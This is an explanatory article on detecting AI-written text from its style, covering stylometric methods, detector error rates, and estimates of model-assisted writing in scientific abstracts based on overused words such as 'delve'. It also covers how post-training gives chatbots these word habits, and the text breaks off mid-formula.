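# Detecting AI-Generated Text from Its Style

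## How style can reveal that a machine wrote a text

AI text detection is the attempt to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Detection from style compares how often certain words, punctuation marks and sentence forms occur in the text with how often people use them. It does not consider who submitted the text or how they worked. The approach grew out of stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which scholars have long used to attribute anonymous or disputed works to their authors.

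### Where a model's habits come from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The committee will", a model might give "meet" a probability of 20% and "consider" 12%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. These probabilities come from training. Developers run the model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make each token that actually came next slightly more probable.

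This first stage produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may answer or may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example answers and on preferences between answers. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes how people supply these preferences. An annotator repeatedly picks the better of two outputs, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Automated preferences can replace the annotator's.

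Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen body of text, such as one novelist's books, which changes the model's weights. In-context prompting gives the model instructions and samples of a style without changing its weights. This difference matters a lot for detection, because a prompt has to work against stylistic habits that fine-tuning can change.

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. Everyone who uses the same version draws on the same weights, and therefore on the same probabilities. The model's quirks therefore add up across all their texts, whereas the quirks of a billion human writers differ and largely cancel out. Suppose that people use some word in one text out of 500 and a model uses it in one out of 50. Nobody reading a single text would notice, but the word would appear in 20,000 of a million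 texts by the model, compared with 2,000 of a million by people.

Chat models differ enough in style that a classifier can tell them apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five models (2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer barely lowered the accuracy, so word choice accounts for much of the difference between models. With four smaller models, asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%. When the researchers varied how randomly one model picked its tokens, a classifier could hardly tell the settings apart, with at most 59.6% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing.

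The comparison of a language model with a single author has limits. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared college essays and Wikipedia entries by people with versions on the same topics by ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model. The frequencies of 27 common words, such as "the", "that" and "not", were enough to tell the human and machine texts apart. Human-written essays also differed sharply from human-written encyclopedia entries, while ChatGPT's essays and entries differed much less, though a second set of prompts widened the gap. But within each kind, ChatGPT's texts varied about as much as those of the many human writers, though around a different average style.

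It is less clear whether all models share one style. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that this similarity was measured against answers to unrelated prompts, and that answers to the same prompt will resemble each other more than those do, whoever writes them. They still found some similarity when they used a stricter comparison. It is therefore plausible that models share some features of style, alongside the individual differences that Sun and colleagues measured.

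### Counting ordinary words: the Federalist Papers

In stylometry, style means a writer's personal habits. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) defines style similarly and distinguishes it from register, which varies with the situation, and genre, which depends on the format. Style is hard to isolate in practice because the features of a text that are easiest to count mostly reflect its subject.

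*Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) is the classic demonstration that style can reveal who wrote a text. It examined the *Federalist* papers, 77 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in newspapers in 1787 and 1788 to win New York's support for the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting claims to twelve of them. Obvious measurements such as average sentence length were useless because both men wrote in the same ornate manner. In the undisputed papers, Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Counting words like "war" did not help either, because they are more frequent in an essay about armies than in one about voting, whoever the author is.

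Articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which writers need on any topic and use without much thought, distinguished Hamilton from Madison. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once in 6,000. A 2,000-word essay should therefore contain it about six times if Hamilton wrote it and a third of a time, on average, if Madison did. Under the Poisson distribution, the simplest model of rare events, the chance that the essay doesn't contain the word at all is e^(−6), or 0.25%, for Hamilton and e^(−1/3), or 72%, for Madison, so its absence alone favours Madison by nearly 300 to 1.

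Mosteller and Wallace repeated this comparison for 30 words and combined the results by adding the logarithms of the odds. They also used a more cautious distribution, which allows an author's rate to vary between essays and so gives weaker odds. As a check, they scored 98 pieces of known authorship as if the author were in doubt, and the main version of the cautious analysis favoured the true author every time. The odds favoured Madison for all twelve disputed papers. They were weakest for No. 55, at 80 to 1, and the next weakest were 800 to 1. To their surprise, a few very common words, including "to", "of", "by" and "there", contributed more to the result than "upon" did.

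In their study of the disputed Federalist papers, Mosteller and Wallace did not fully trust their largest odds, because odds of millions to one hold only if the model of the situation is right. They worried about what they called outrageous events, such as Madison heavily revising a draft by Hamilton. They thought this was unlikely to have happened in 1788, but the same complication is now routine in AI-edited text, which a person drafts and a model then revises.

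*The Exact Analysis of Text* (Nerbonne, 2007) explains that later authorship research kept two of the study's principles, which were to look for evidence in frequent words and to combine many weak signals. Frequent words are also hard to disguise because writers have little conscious control over them. AI detection uses both principles but faces a harder problem. Mosteller and Wallace had two candidates and ample samples from each, whereas a detector has to distinguish a few models, which their makers keep replacing, from all human writers.

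### Three kinds of detector

Detectors that count features follow the Federalist study most closely. A program measures a text's vocabulary, punctuation or sentence length, and a simple classifier such as logistic regression uses the measurements to estimate the probability that the text is AI-generated. According to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026), such methods need little computing power, are easy to interpret, and often work well on text from older models.

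A different approach tests how predictable a text is to a language model. Models tend to write text that they rate as probable, so predictable text looks machine-made. One well-known method, DetectGPT, makes small changes to a passage and checks whether its probability drops, as it tends to when the model wrote the passage. These tests work best with access to the model that wrote the text, but Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) note in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that testers must use a substitute for closed commercial models.

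Neural detectors, such as the commercial services GPTZero and Pangram, are themselves language models. Their developers fine-tune them on large sets of texts labeled as human or AI, from which the models learn to distinguish the two. The detectors do extremely well on texts like those in the training set and less reliably on others, and they seldom show which properties of a text led to its label.

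Unlike all of these, watermarking relies on a signal that the model's operator adds deliberately, for example by making the model favour words from a secret list, which a checker can later test for. It therefore works only where the operator cooperates. Ball (2026) reports in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marking of generated text, and that providers of older systems were given until 2 December 2026 to comply.

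### Thresholds and errors

Most detectors give each text a score, say from 0 to 1, and label it "AI" if the score is at or above a threshold that somebody has chosen. Two rates describe the detector's performance at that threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human texts it labels as AI, and the detection rate is the share of AI texts it labels as AI. The AI texts it misses are called false negatives. The table shows how an invented detector performs at three thresholds on 100 human and 100 AI texts.

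| Threshold | Human texts with the label "AI" | AI texts with the label "AI" | False positive rate | Detection rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 20% | 98% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 8 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 8% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1% | 70% | 0.84 |

Every row uses the same detector, but raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 reduces the number of human writers falsely accused by 19 and increases the number of AI texts missed by 28. No threshold removes both errors as long as some human texts score higher than some AI texts, and which error to tolerate depends on the use. A school that punishes students because of a flag should want the bottom row, while someone filtering spam might prefer the top one. A detection rate is almost meaningless without its false positive rate, because a program that labels every text as AI detects 100% of AI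 texts.

AUROC, or AUC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. If each of the 100 AI texts is paired with each of the 100 human texts, AUROC is the share of the 10,000 pairs in which the AI text has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) reports 0.97 for a feature-counting classifier that separated human from AI-generated text, and 0.80 for the same approach on human versus AI-edited text. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that matter for accusations, so the paper also gives the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate of 5%.

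Macro-F1 measures performance at one threshold. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for the "human" and "AI" classes. Each F1 score combines the share of texts given a label that actually belong to that class with the share of texts in the class that were given the label. The formula is 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Unlike accuracy, macro-F1 is always low when a program ignores the rarer class. If 95 texts out of 100 are human, a program that labels everything "human" is 95% accurate, but its F1 for the AI class is zero and its macro-F1 is about 0.49.

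### One text or a whole collection

A detector can give a good estimate of how much of a collection is AI-written even when it can't establish whether a particular text is. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the table flags 90% of AI-written texts and 8% of human-written ones. Suppose it flags 1,620 of 10,000 essays, or 16.2%. If its error rates hold for these essays, the true share of AI text is (16.2 − 8) ÷ (90 − 8) = 10%, or 1,000 essays. However, only 900 of the flagged essays are AI-written. The other 720 are by people, and this calculation can't show which are which.

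Liang and colleagues estimated how much of a whole collection of peer reviews was AI-written, without judging individual reviews. They treated reviews for AI conferences as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, where P describes how human reviewers write, Q describes how a model writes when it reviews the same kind of paper, and α is the unknown AI share. To estimate P and Q, they recorded which adjectives occur in sentences of known origin. After testing the method on mixtures whose true share they knew, they chose the α that made the adjectives in the new reviews most probable. For reviews submitted to four conferences in 2023 and early 2024, they estimated that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. They found no significant sign of this in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

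More recent figures are higher. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) estimates that models processed at least 33% of Korean abstracts in 2026. The estimate is based on marker words, whose use rose sharply after chatbots spread. It is a minimum because it leaves out AI-processed abstracts that contain none of these words. One of the words, a verb meaning "suggest", appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, compared with the 5.3% that earlier trends predicted. This gap is strong evidence of AI use in the collection as a whole but weak evidence about any single abstract, since by these figures about a quarter of the abstracts containing the verb would have contained it anyway.

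People also pick up words from chatbots. The Reuters Institute reports that words ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve", became more common in conversational podcasts, where a model is unlikely to have written the script. A writer who uses such a word may have learned it from a chatbot, or from other people who use one.

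## Overused words and how they are measured

The estimate for Korean abstracts adapts a method that Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) introduced for English in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They took the idea from epidemiology, where statisticians estimated the Covid pandemic's death toll by comparing each year's deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The surplus is called excess mortality. Excess vocabulary similarly measures how much more often words appear than expected from earlier years. Measuring it requires a long run of writing from before and after chatbots spread, but no sample of AI-generated text.

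### Counting the surplus

Kobak and colleagues collected 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, a large index of biomedical research. For every word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it at least once. They then predicted the share for 2024 from the shares for 2021 and 2022. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, might already have influenced some of that year's abstracts.

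The expected share for 2024 is the 2022 share plus twice the rise between 2021 and 2022. If 2.0% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 2.2% did in 2022, its expected share for 2024 is 2.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.6%. If the word actually appeared in 5.0% of abstracts that year, the gap is 5.0 − 2.6 = 2.4 percentage points, and the ratio is 5.0 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.9. For a word in decline, the expected share stays at the 2022 level, which makes any measured surplus smaller.

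The ratio is more useful for finding overused words that are rare, and the gap for finding common ones. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected but was still rare. "Potential" had a gap of 5.2 points, "findings" 4.1 and "crucial" 3.7. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap as large as one point.

Many words had been in excess once before, during the pandemic. Using their thresholds, the researchers counted 190 excess words in 2021 and 454 in 2024, with forms such as "delve" and "delves" counted separately. They labelled every excess word since 2013 as a content word or a style word, without seeing which year it came from. The excess words during the pandemic were almost all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", and content words are mostly nouns. In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs.

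An epidemic brings new nouns into papers because it gives researchers a new subject. A model that polishes an abstract about kidney disease keeps the subject but changes the wording around it, adding verbs and adjectives that its post-training has made it use more often. The same words therefore become more common in unrelated fields at once. It is hard to think of anything other than a shared writing tool that would make cardiologists and dentists all take up "underscores" within two years.

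If the surplus does come from models, each gap is also a minimum for the share of abstracts they processed. An abstract adds at most one to the count for "potential", so a gap of 5.2 points means that models processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. To combine several words without counting any abstract twice, Kobak and colleagues measured the share of abstracts containing at least one word from a set and compared it with its earlier trend. A set of 291 rare style words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "across", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. For comparison, four Covid words had a combined gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

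The minimum was about 5% for abstracts from the United Kingdom and about 20% for those from China and South Korea. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference may not be real, because native English speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words.

### From a gap to a share of papers

A minimum of 13.5% is compatible with a true share of 15% or 80%. To narrow the range, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, went back to the arithmetic. Let β be the share of papers that a model helped to write, which is the unknown. Let p_human be the share of papers written without a model that contain a given word, and p_LLM the corresponding share of papers written with one. The share of all papers that contain the word, q, then follows from the same kind of mixture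 that Liang and colleagues used for peer reviews:

q = (1 − β)p_human + βp_LLM

Subtracting p_human from both sides gives q − p_human = β(p_LLM − p_human), and therefore

β = (q − p_human) ÷ (p_LLM − p_human)

Counting supplies q, and the pre-2023 trend supplies p_human. Nobody can observe p_LLM directly, and estimates from model-written samples depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Two earlier studies that used such samples for the same set of computer science abstracts from early 2024 arrived at 35% and 18%. Holzwarth and colleagues avoided the problem by putting in the largest value that p_LLM could possibly have, which is 1. This makes the denominator as large as it can be and the result as small as it can be:

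β ≥ (q − p_human) ÷ (1 − p_human)

In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected from the old trend. Dividing this 17-point gap by 0.67 gives the new lower bound on the share of abstracts processed by models, about 25%. The bound is higher than the gap because a third of those abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Even if models put the word into every abstract they processed, only the other two thirds would add to the gap.

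Models do not put "these" into every abstract, so 25% is still too low. A set of marker words gives a closer bound, because a text that a model has worked on is much more likely to contain at least one of a hundred words than any particular one. As the set grows, p_LLM approaches 1 and the bound approaches β. But p_human also approaches 1, since people use these words too, and the formula then divides one tiny number by another. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried a series of sets, each including more common words than the last, discarded those whose standard error exceeded 2.5 percentage points, and kept the highest remaining bound. They treated this bound as an estimate of β itself, because nearly all papers usually contained a marker from the chosen set.

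They applied this to 1.19 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical papers. The table shows their estimates for December 2025. A model has more chances to leave a marker in a long text, so the last column shows the results of the same calculation on random samples of 255 words, about the length of an abstract.

| Part of the paper | Whole text | Samples of 255 words |
|---|---|---|
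| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

The 89% is the share of papers in which a model changed the wording somewhere, perhaps in a single section, not the share of text that models wrote. For a random 255-word passage from a paper, the estimate is 40%. Authors seem to use models much more for discussing results than for describing procedures, where the wording is often standard and a mistake would be serious.

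To check the procedure, the researchers simulated 100,000 texts from before a model arrived and 100,000 from after, with 500 marker words that the model used between 1.5 and 6 times as often as people did. They varied the share of AI-assisted texts from 0 to 100%, and the procedure recovered it to within two percentage points every time. This confirms the arithmetic but not whether the trend gives the right p_human, because the simulated people kept using each word exactly as often as before.

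### If people's own usage has changed

Everything so far assumes that, without chatbots, each word's use would have followed its old trend. Ordinary drift from that trend is a minor problem. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* tested the assumption on years before ChatGPT, when the true share of AI text was zero. In the least favourable test, which predicted 2022 from 2017 and 2018 alone, sets of marker words produced a false surplus of at most 2.9 points, far below the 33 points found for 2026.

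The formula of Holzwarth and colleagues is more sensitive to errors in the expected human share, however, because it divides by 1 − p_human. To compare countries, they used a fixed set of 251 marker words, at least one of which appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. Their estimate of 68% for 2025 implies an expected human share of about 84%, since (0.95 − 0.84) ÷ (1 − 0.84) is 0.69. If people had picked up some of these words from chatbots and the human share had risen to 90%, the estimate would be 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 50%. An error of six points in the trend would lower the estimate by almost 20 points, so the choice between this formula and the plain gap depends largely on how far the trend can be trusted. For Korean abstracts in 2026, the formula gives 72%, more than double the 33% from the plain gap.

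The main reason for doubt is that people pick up words from chatbots, as the podcasts mentioned earlier suggest. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, screened with a classifier to exclude scripted speech. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above that of its comparison words between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, but the increase was clear for only 13.

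Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. When the players later described new pictures with no chatbot present, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The result shows that people easily copy a chatbot's words, but because the test came only three minutes after the game, it provides little evidence about how long they keep using them.

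Such copying probably explains little of the surplus of rare words in papers. In the journals of the publisher MDPI, the share of articles containing "delve" rose nearly tenfold, from 0.5% in 2022 to 4.9% in 2024, while the word's use in speech rose by less than half. "Underscore" surged in papers but became less common in science and technology podcasts. The effect of copying is harder to judge for common words. If authors had started using "these" just 10% more often on their own, this would account for about 3 points of its 17-point surplus. Holzwarth and colleagues think that changes in people's own vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. They also cite a publisher's survey from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents reported using models for writing assistance, so an estimate well above half is plausible even if 89% is somewhat high.

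### The rise and fall of "delve"

Imitation makes the surplus too large, and avoidance makes it too small. The best-known example of avoidance is "delve". Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tracked the word through 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines and found that it was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025.

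In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million MDPI articles for 80 suspected marker words. For six of these words, the table gives the share of articles that contain each one.

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
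| underscores | 0.8% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| crucial | 29.8% | 30.0% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| enhance | 28.1% | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| thus | 58.6% | 57.1% | 57.2% | 56.5% | 52.8% |

Thirty of the 80 words became less common between 2024 and 2025. "Thus" was on the list because a chatbot named it when Thelwall and Kousha asked for typical AI words, but its use declined throughout. Asking a model which words AI overuses is evidently not a reliable way to identify them.

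Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words month by month in abstracts on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review. They found that "delve" became less common while "underscores" kept rising, and they attribute the difference to publicity. In March and April 2024, several research papers, including Liang and colleagues' study of peer reviews, named words that ChatGPT overuses, among them "intricate", "meticulous" and "pivotal". The publicised words began to decline in April 2024. "Significant", which Geng and Trotta had identified in a less widely cited paper, kept rising. They suggest that fewer people had heard that ChatGPT overuses it, and that such an ordinary word would not arouse suspicion anyway. "Is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, continued to decline.

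Another group of researchers attributed the fall to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have produced a later drop, and they seem to be right about the timing. The podcast study also found that "delve" stayed at or near the top of ChatGPT's preferences in several successive models, and that the preference weakened markedly in GPT-5, which came out long after the decline began. Authors apparently kept using models but removed the overused words or told the model to avoid them. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini not to use four of the words while revising abstracts, it used them less but did not stop.

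New models do change the list over longer periods. In the Korean study, five models wrote abstracts from the titles of 2019 articles. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, used the verb for "contribute" in 77% of its drafts, while two OpenAI models from 2026 used it in 5% and 6%. In real abstracts, the same verb rose until 2025 and then fell back as the verb for "suggest" replaced it. Not every surplus word fits this explanation. "Structural" rose from about 2% of Korean abstracts to 15%, yet none of the five models used it in more than 6% of its texts under any prompt.

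A fixed list of marker words therefore goes out of date, starting with the best-known words. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) found that in abstracts up to April 2026, "delve" and "insight" had risen and then declined, while "across" and "align" were still becoming more common. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of chatbot use in full papers rose from 52% to 77% in 2025, but someone who looked only for "delve" that year would have concluded that scientists were giving up chatbots.

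### How much of the vocabulary is affected

Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 common English words, counting all forms of a word as one, and found that only 1,066 changed course after 2022. Of these, 796 surged, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined. Word use changed most in computer science and least in mathematics, perhaps because so much mathematical writing consists of formulas. The variety of words within papers did not change abruptly in 2022.

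Bekkerman and colleagues call a thousand words negligible next to the tens of millions of different words in the papers they studied. This comparison understates the change, because most of those words are very rare. The usage trend changed for 7% of the common words they tested, including some that occur in half of all papers, so a small set of words can leave traces in almost all papers.

The words in decline are short and plain, such as "good", "happen" and "show". Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, describe the change as replacement. They compared more than 37,000 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that "utilize" had become more common relative to "use", "comprehensive" relative to "good", and "subsequently" relative to "then". To test whether models were responsible, they collected the prompts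 that colleagues and students used to improve their writing, and had GPT-3.5 revise 3,000 paragraphs from 2022 papers with those prompts. Some words rose or fell in the revisions as they had in the published papers. The decline of plain words is useful evidence because people rarely think to restore them.

### A marker word in a single paper

In 2022, when almost no author could have used ChatGPT, 83% of biomedical papers already contained at least one of the 251 marker words. A detector that flagged every paper containing one of these words would therefore have had a false positive rate of 83%.

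A marker is still weak evidence of AI assistance, even though model use has become widespread since then. By Holzwarth and colleagues' figures, a model helped with 68 of every 100 papers from 2025. Nearly all of those 68 contain a marker, but so do about 27 of the other 32. About 72% of papers with a marker (68 of 95) are therefore AI-assisted, barely more than the 68% of all papers from that year.

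Rare words are stronger evidence of AI use than common ones. Thelwall and Kousha calculate what share of the articles containing a given word would have it because of a model, assuming that models caused the whole increase since 2021. The share is 51% for "crucial", because the word was already common, 78% for "delve" and 97% for "underscores". Of 1,000 articles with "underscores", about 30 would therefore contain it without a model's help, and more if some authors have picked it up by imitation. The other 970 include papers whose authors wrote every sentence themselves and then asked a chatbot to translate or correct them.

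The risk of a false accusation also differs between writers. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of the 251 words, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. Many of these words are less common but part of an educated vocabulary, and fluent writers were already using them. By 2025 the two percentages were almost equal, at 96% and 95%.

Several marker words in one paper are more suspicious than one, but they are not independent evidence. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that 59% of biomedical papers with "delve" in 2024 also contained "underscore", while about 16% of papers with "underscore" contained "delve". A person who likes formal prose may also use both. A classifier that combines many words has to learn how much evidence each one adds to the others, which requires examples of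 human writing in the same genre.

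## Why post-training gives models a recognisable style

In principle, a base model should use each word about as often as people do. Its training score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. Suppose "underscores" follows a certain phrase in 2% of human texts. If the model gives the word a probability of p there, its average score is 0.02 log p + 0.98 log(1 − p), which is highest when p is 2%, so overusing the word lowers the score. Yet chatbots use some words many times as often as people do. Juzek and Ward (2024) call this mismatch "the puzzle of lexical overrepresentation" in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*.

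### Candidate causes

Juzek and Ward studied 21 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores", that had surged in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, such as a new disease. ChatGPT-3.5 also used these words significantly more than people did when it wrote its own versions of about 10,000 abstracts. They listed several possible causes, more than one of which could contribute at once: the text from the first stage of training, the example answers from post-training, the model's architecture, algorithms such as the one that splits text into tokens, the request for scientific prose, and human feedback.

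The words might be common in ChatGPT's training text. OpenAI has not published that text, so Juzek and Ward searched likely sources, including Wikipedia, news and arXiv abstracts. The 21 words were far rarer in all of them than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Another theory was that "delve" came from Nigerian English, through workers who helped train the model. In a collection of texts from different English-speaking countries, the words were not especially frequent in any variety of English. This test is weak because the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, and "delve" occurred about 0.6 times per million words even in PubMed abstracts from 2020. Speakers of one variety could use "delve" several times as often, and the collection would still contain only a handful of examples.

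To test whether architecture was the cause, the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which share an architecture and most algorithms. They measured how unpredictable human and ChatGPT abstracts were to each version. For the base version, the results were almost the same, at 1.616 for the human abstracts and 1.633 for ChatGPT's. For the chat version, ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable, at 0.886 compared with 1.051 for the human ones. The shared architecture cannot explain this difference, so post-training is the most likely cause. But the measurement covers whole abstracts, not just the 21 words, and it cannot separate the effect of example answers from that of human feedback.

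### Words that appear after post-training

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, then counted words directly. They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of a small Meta model, Llama 3.2-3B, continue the first halves. One was the base model and the other was Instruct, the assistant Meta made from the base model by post-training. Each version wrote more than two million words. The table shows how often some words occurred per million.

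| Word | Base | Instruct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 | 16 |

The ratio for "nuanced" is very uncertain because a rate of 0.6 per million amounts to one or two occurrences. The ratio for "underscore" is more reliable, since the word occurs roughly 10 times in the base model's text and 275 times in the assistant's. "Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct kept to the subject while the base model did not. Some of the differences therefore come from the assistant's greater ability to stay on topic.

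Juzek and Ward also compared Instruct's text with the real second halves of the abstracts, to check whether post-training had merely corrected the base model's underuse of some words. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did. This overuse is hard to attribute to the first stage of training.

It is less clear which part of post-training is responsible. Besides learning from preferences, Instruct was trained on example answers, safety and tool use. Juzek and Ward consider preferences the most plausible cause because none of the other steps is known to make models overuse words. This is a reasonable guess, but their comparison cannot test it because it does not separate the effects of these steps.

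A small open model may also be a poor substitute for a commercial chatbot. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" in answers to the same prompts. People used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. Ten of twelve small open models used it less than 0.5 times, although most of the twelve had had some post-training.

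For single words, the evidence extends to a commercial model. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini write the second halves of news sentences from before ChatGPT. In 100,000 English completions, "emphasize" appeared 5,180 times, compared with 16 times in the human originals. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of English training text. But OpenAI has not released the base model, so nobody outside the company can check whether it also overuses these words.

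### Whether raters prefer the words

If preferences are the cause, people who compare two answers should tend to pick the one with more of these words. The 2024 study tested this with 201 recruits from India, but the result was inconclusive. Recruits tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. They showed no clear preference about the other words. ChatGPT also had to include certain words in the abstracts, whether or not they suited the content.

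For the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward let the words occur naturally. For each of 50 abstracts, Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions from the same keywords. They discarded versions that were the wrong length or contained the best-known AI words, such as "delve". They scored each remaining version by adding up how much more often Instruct used each of its words than the base model did. They then paired the highest-scoring version of each abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences and closely matched lengths.

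They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries where English is widely used. Each recruit chose the better abstract in each of 20 pairs. The versions rich in Instruct's favoured words won 52.4% of the 4,039 valid choices.

The researchers excluded 46.8% of the recruits, mostly because they failed attention checks. Such rates are not unusual in online studies, but the excluded recruits may have resembled real raters, who may also work in a hurry. The paired abstracts could also differ in sentence structure or other ways that influenced the choice.

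The statistics are a more serious problem. Juzek and Ward's main test found the preference significant, but it treated all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them and all concerned the same 30 pairs. A second analysis allowed for this and also estimated the preference at 52.4%, but it tested whether this figure differs from zero instead of from 50%, the value expected if people had no preference. The published numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 55%, so the experiment is consistent with a slight preference but does not establish one.

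The result also varied with the words. The high-scoring version won only 46.6% of the time in pairs where it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that the word may have stood out to readers, as "delve" had. If so, people may prefer a certain style only as long as they do not notice it.

It is also uncertain why raters would prefer such words. Someone skimming an unfamiliar text may take a word like "underscore" as a sign of quality because judging the content takes longer. Raters also tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward therefore suggest that models may be speeding up a language change that younger people had already begun.

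### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Even a preference of 52.4% could have a large effect. Raters only choose between texts that already exist, whereas training changes which texts the model writes. In a common form of preference training, developers give each answer a reward, which is a score that represents how much raters like it. They then adjust the model to raise its average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from the known solution to this problem, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to

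old probability × e^(r/β)

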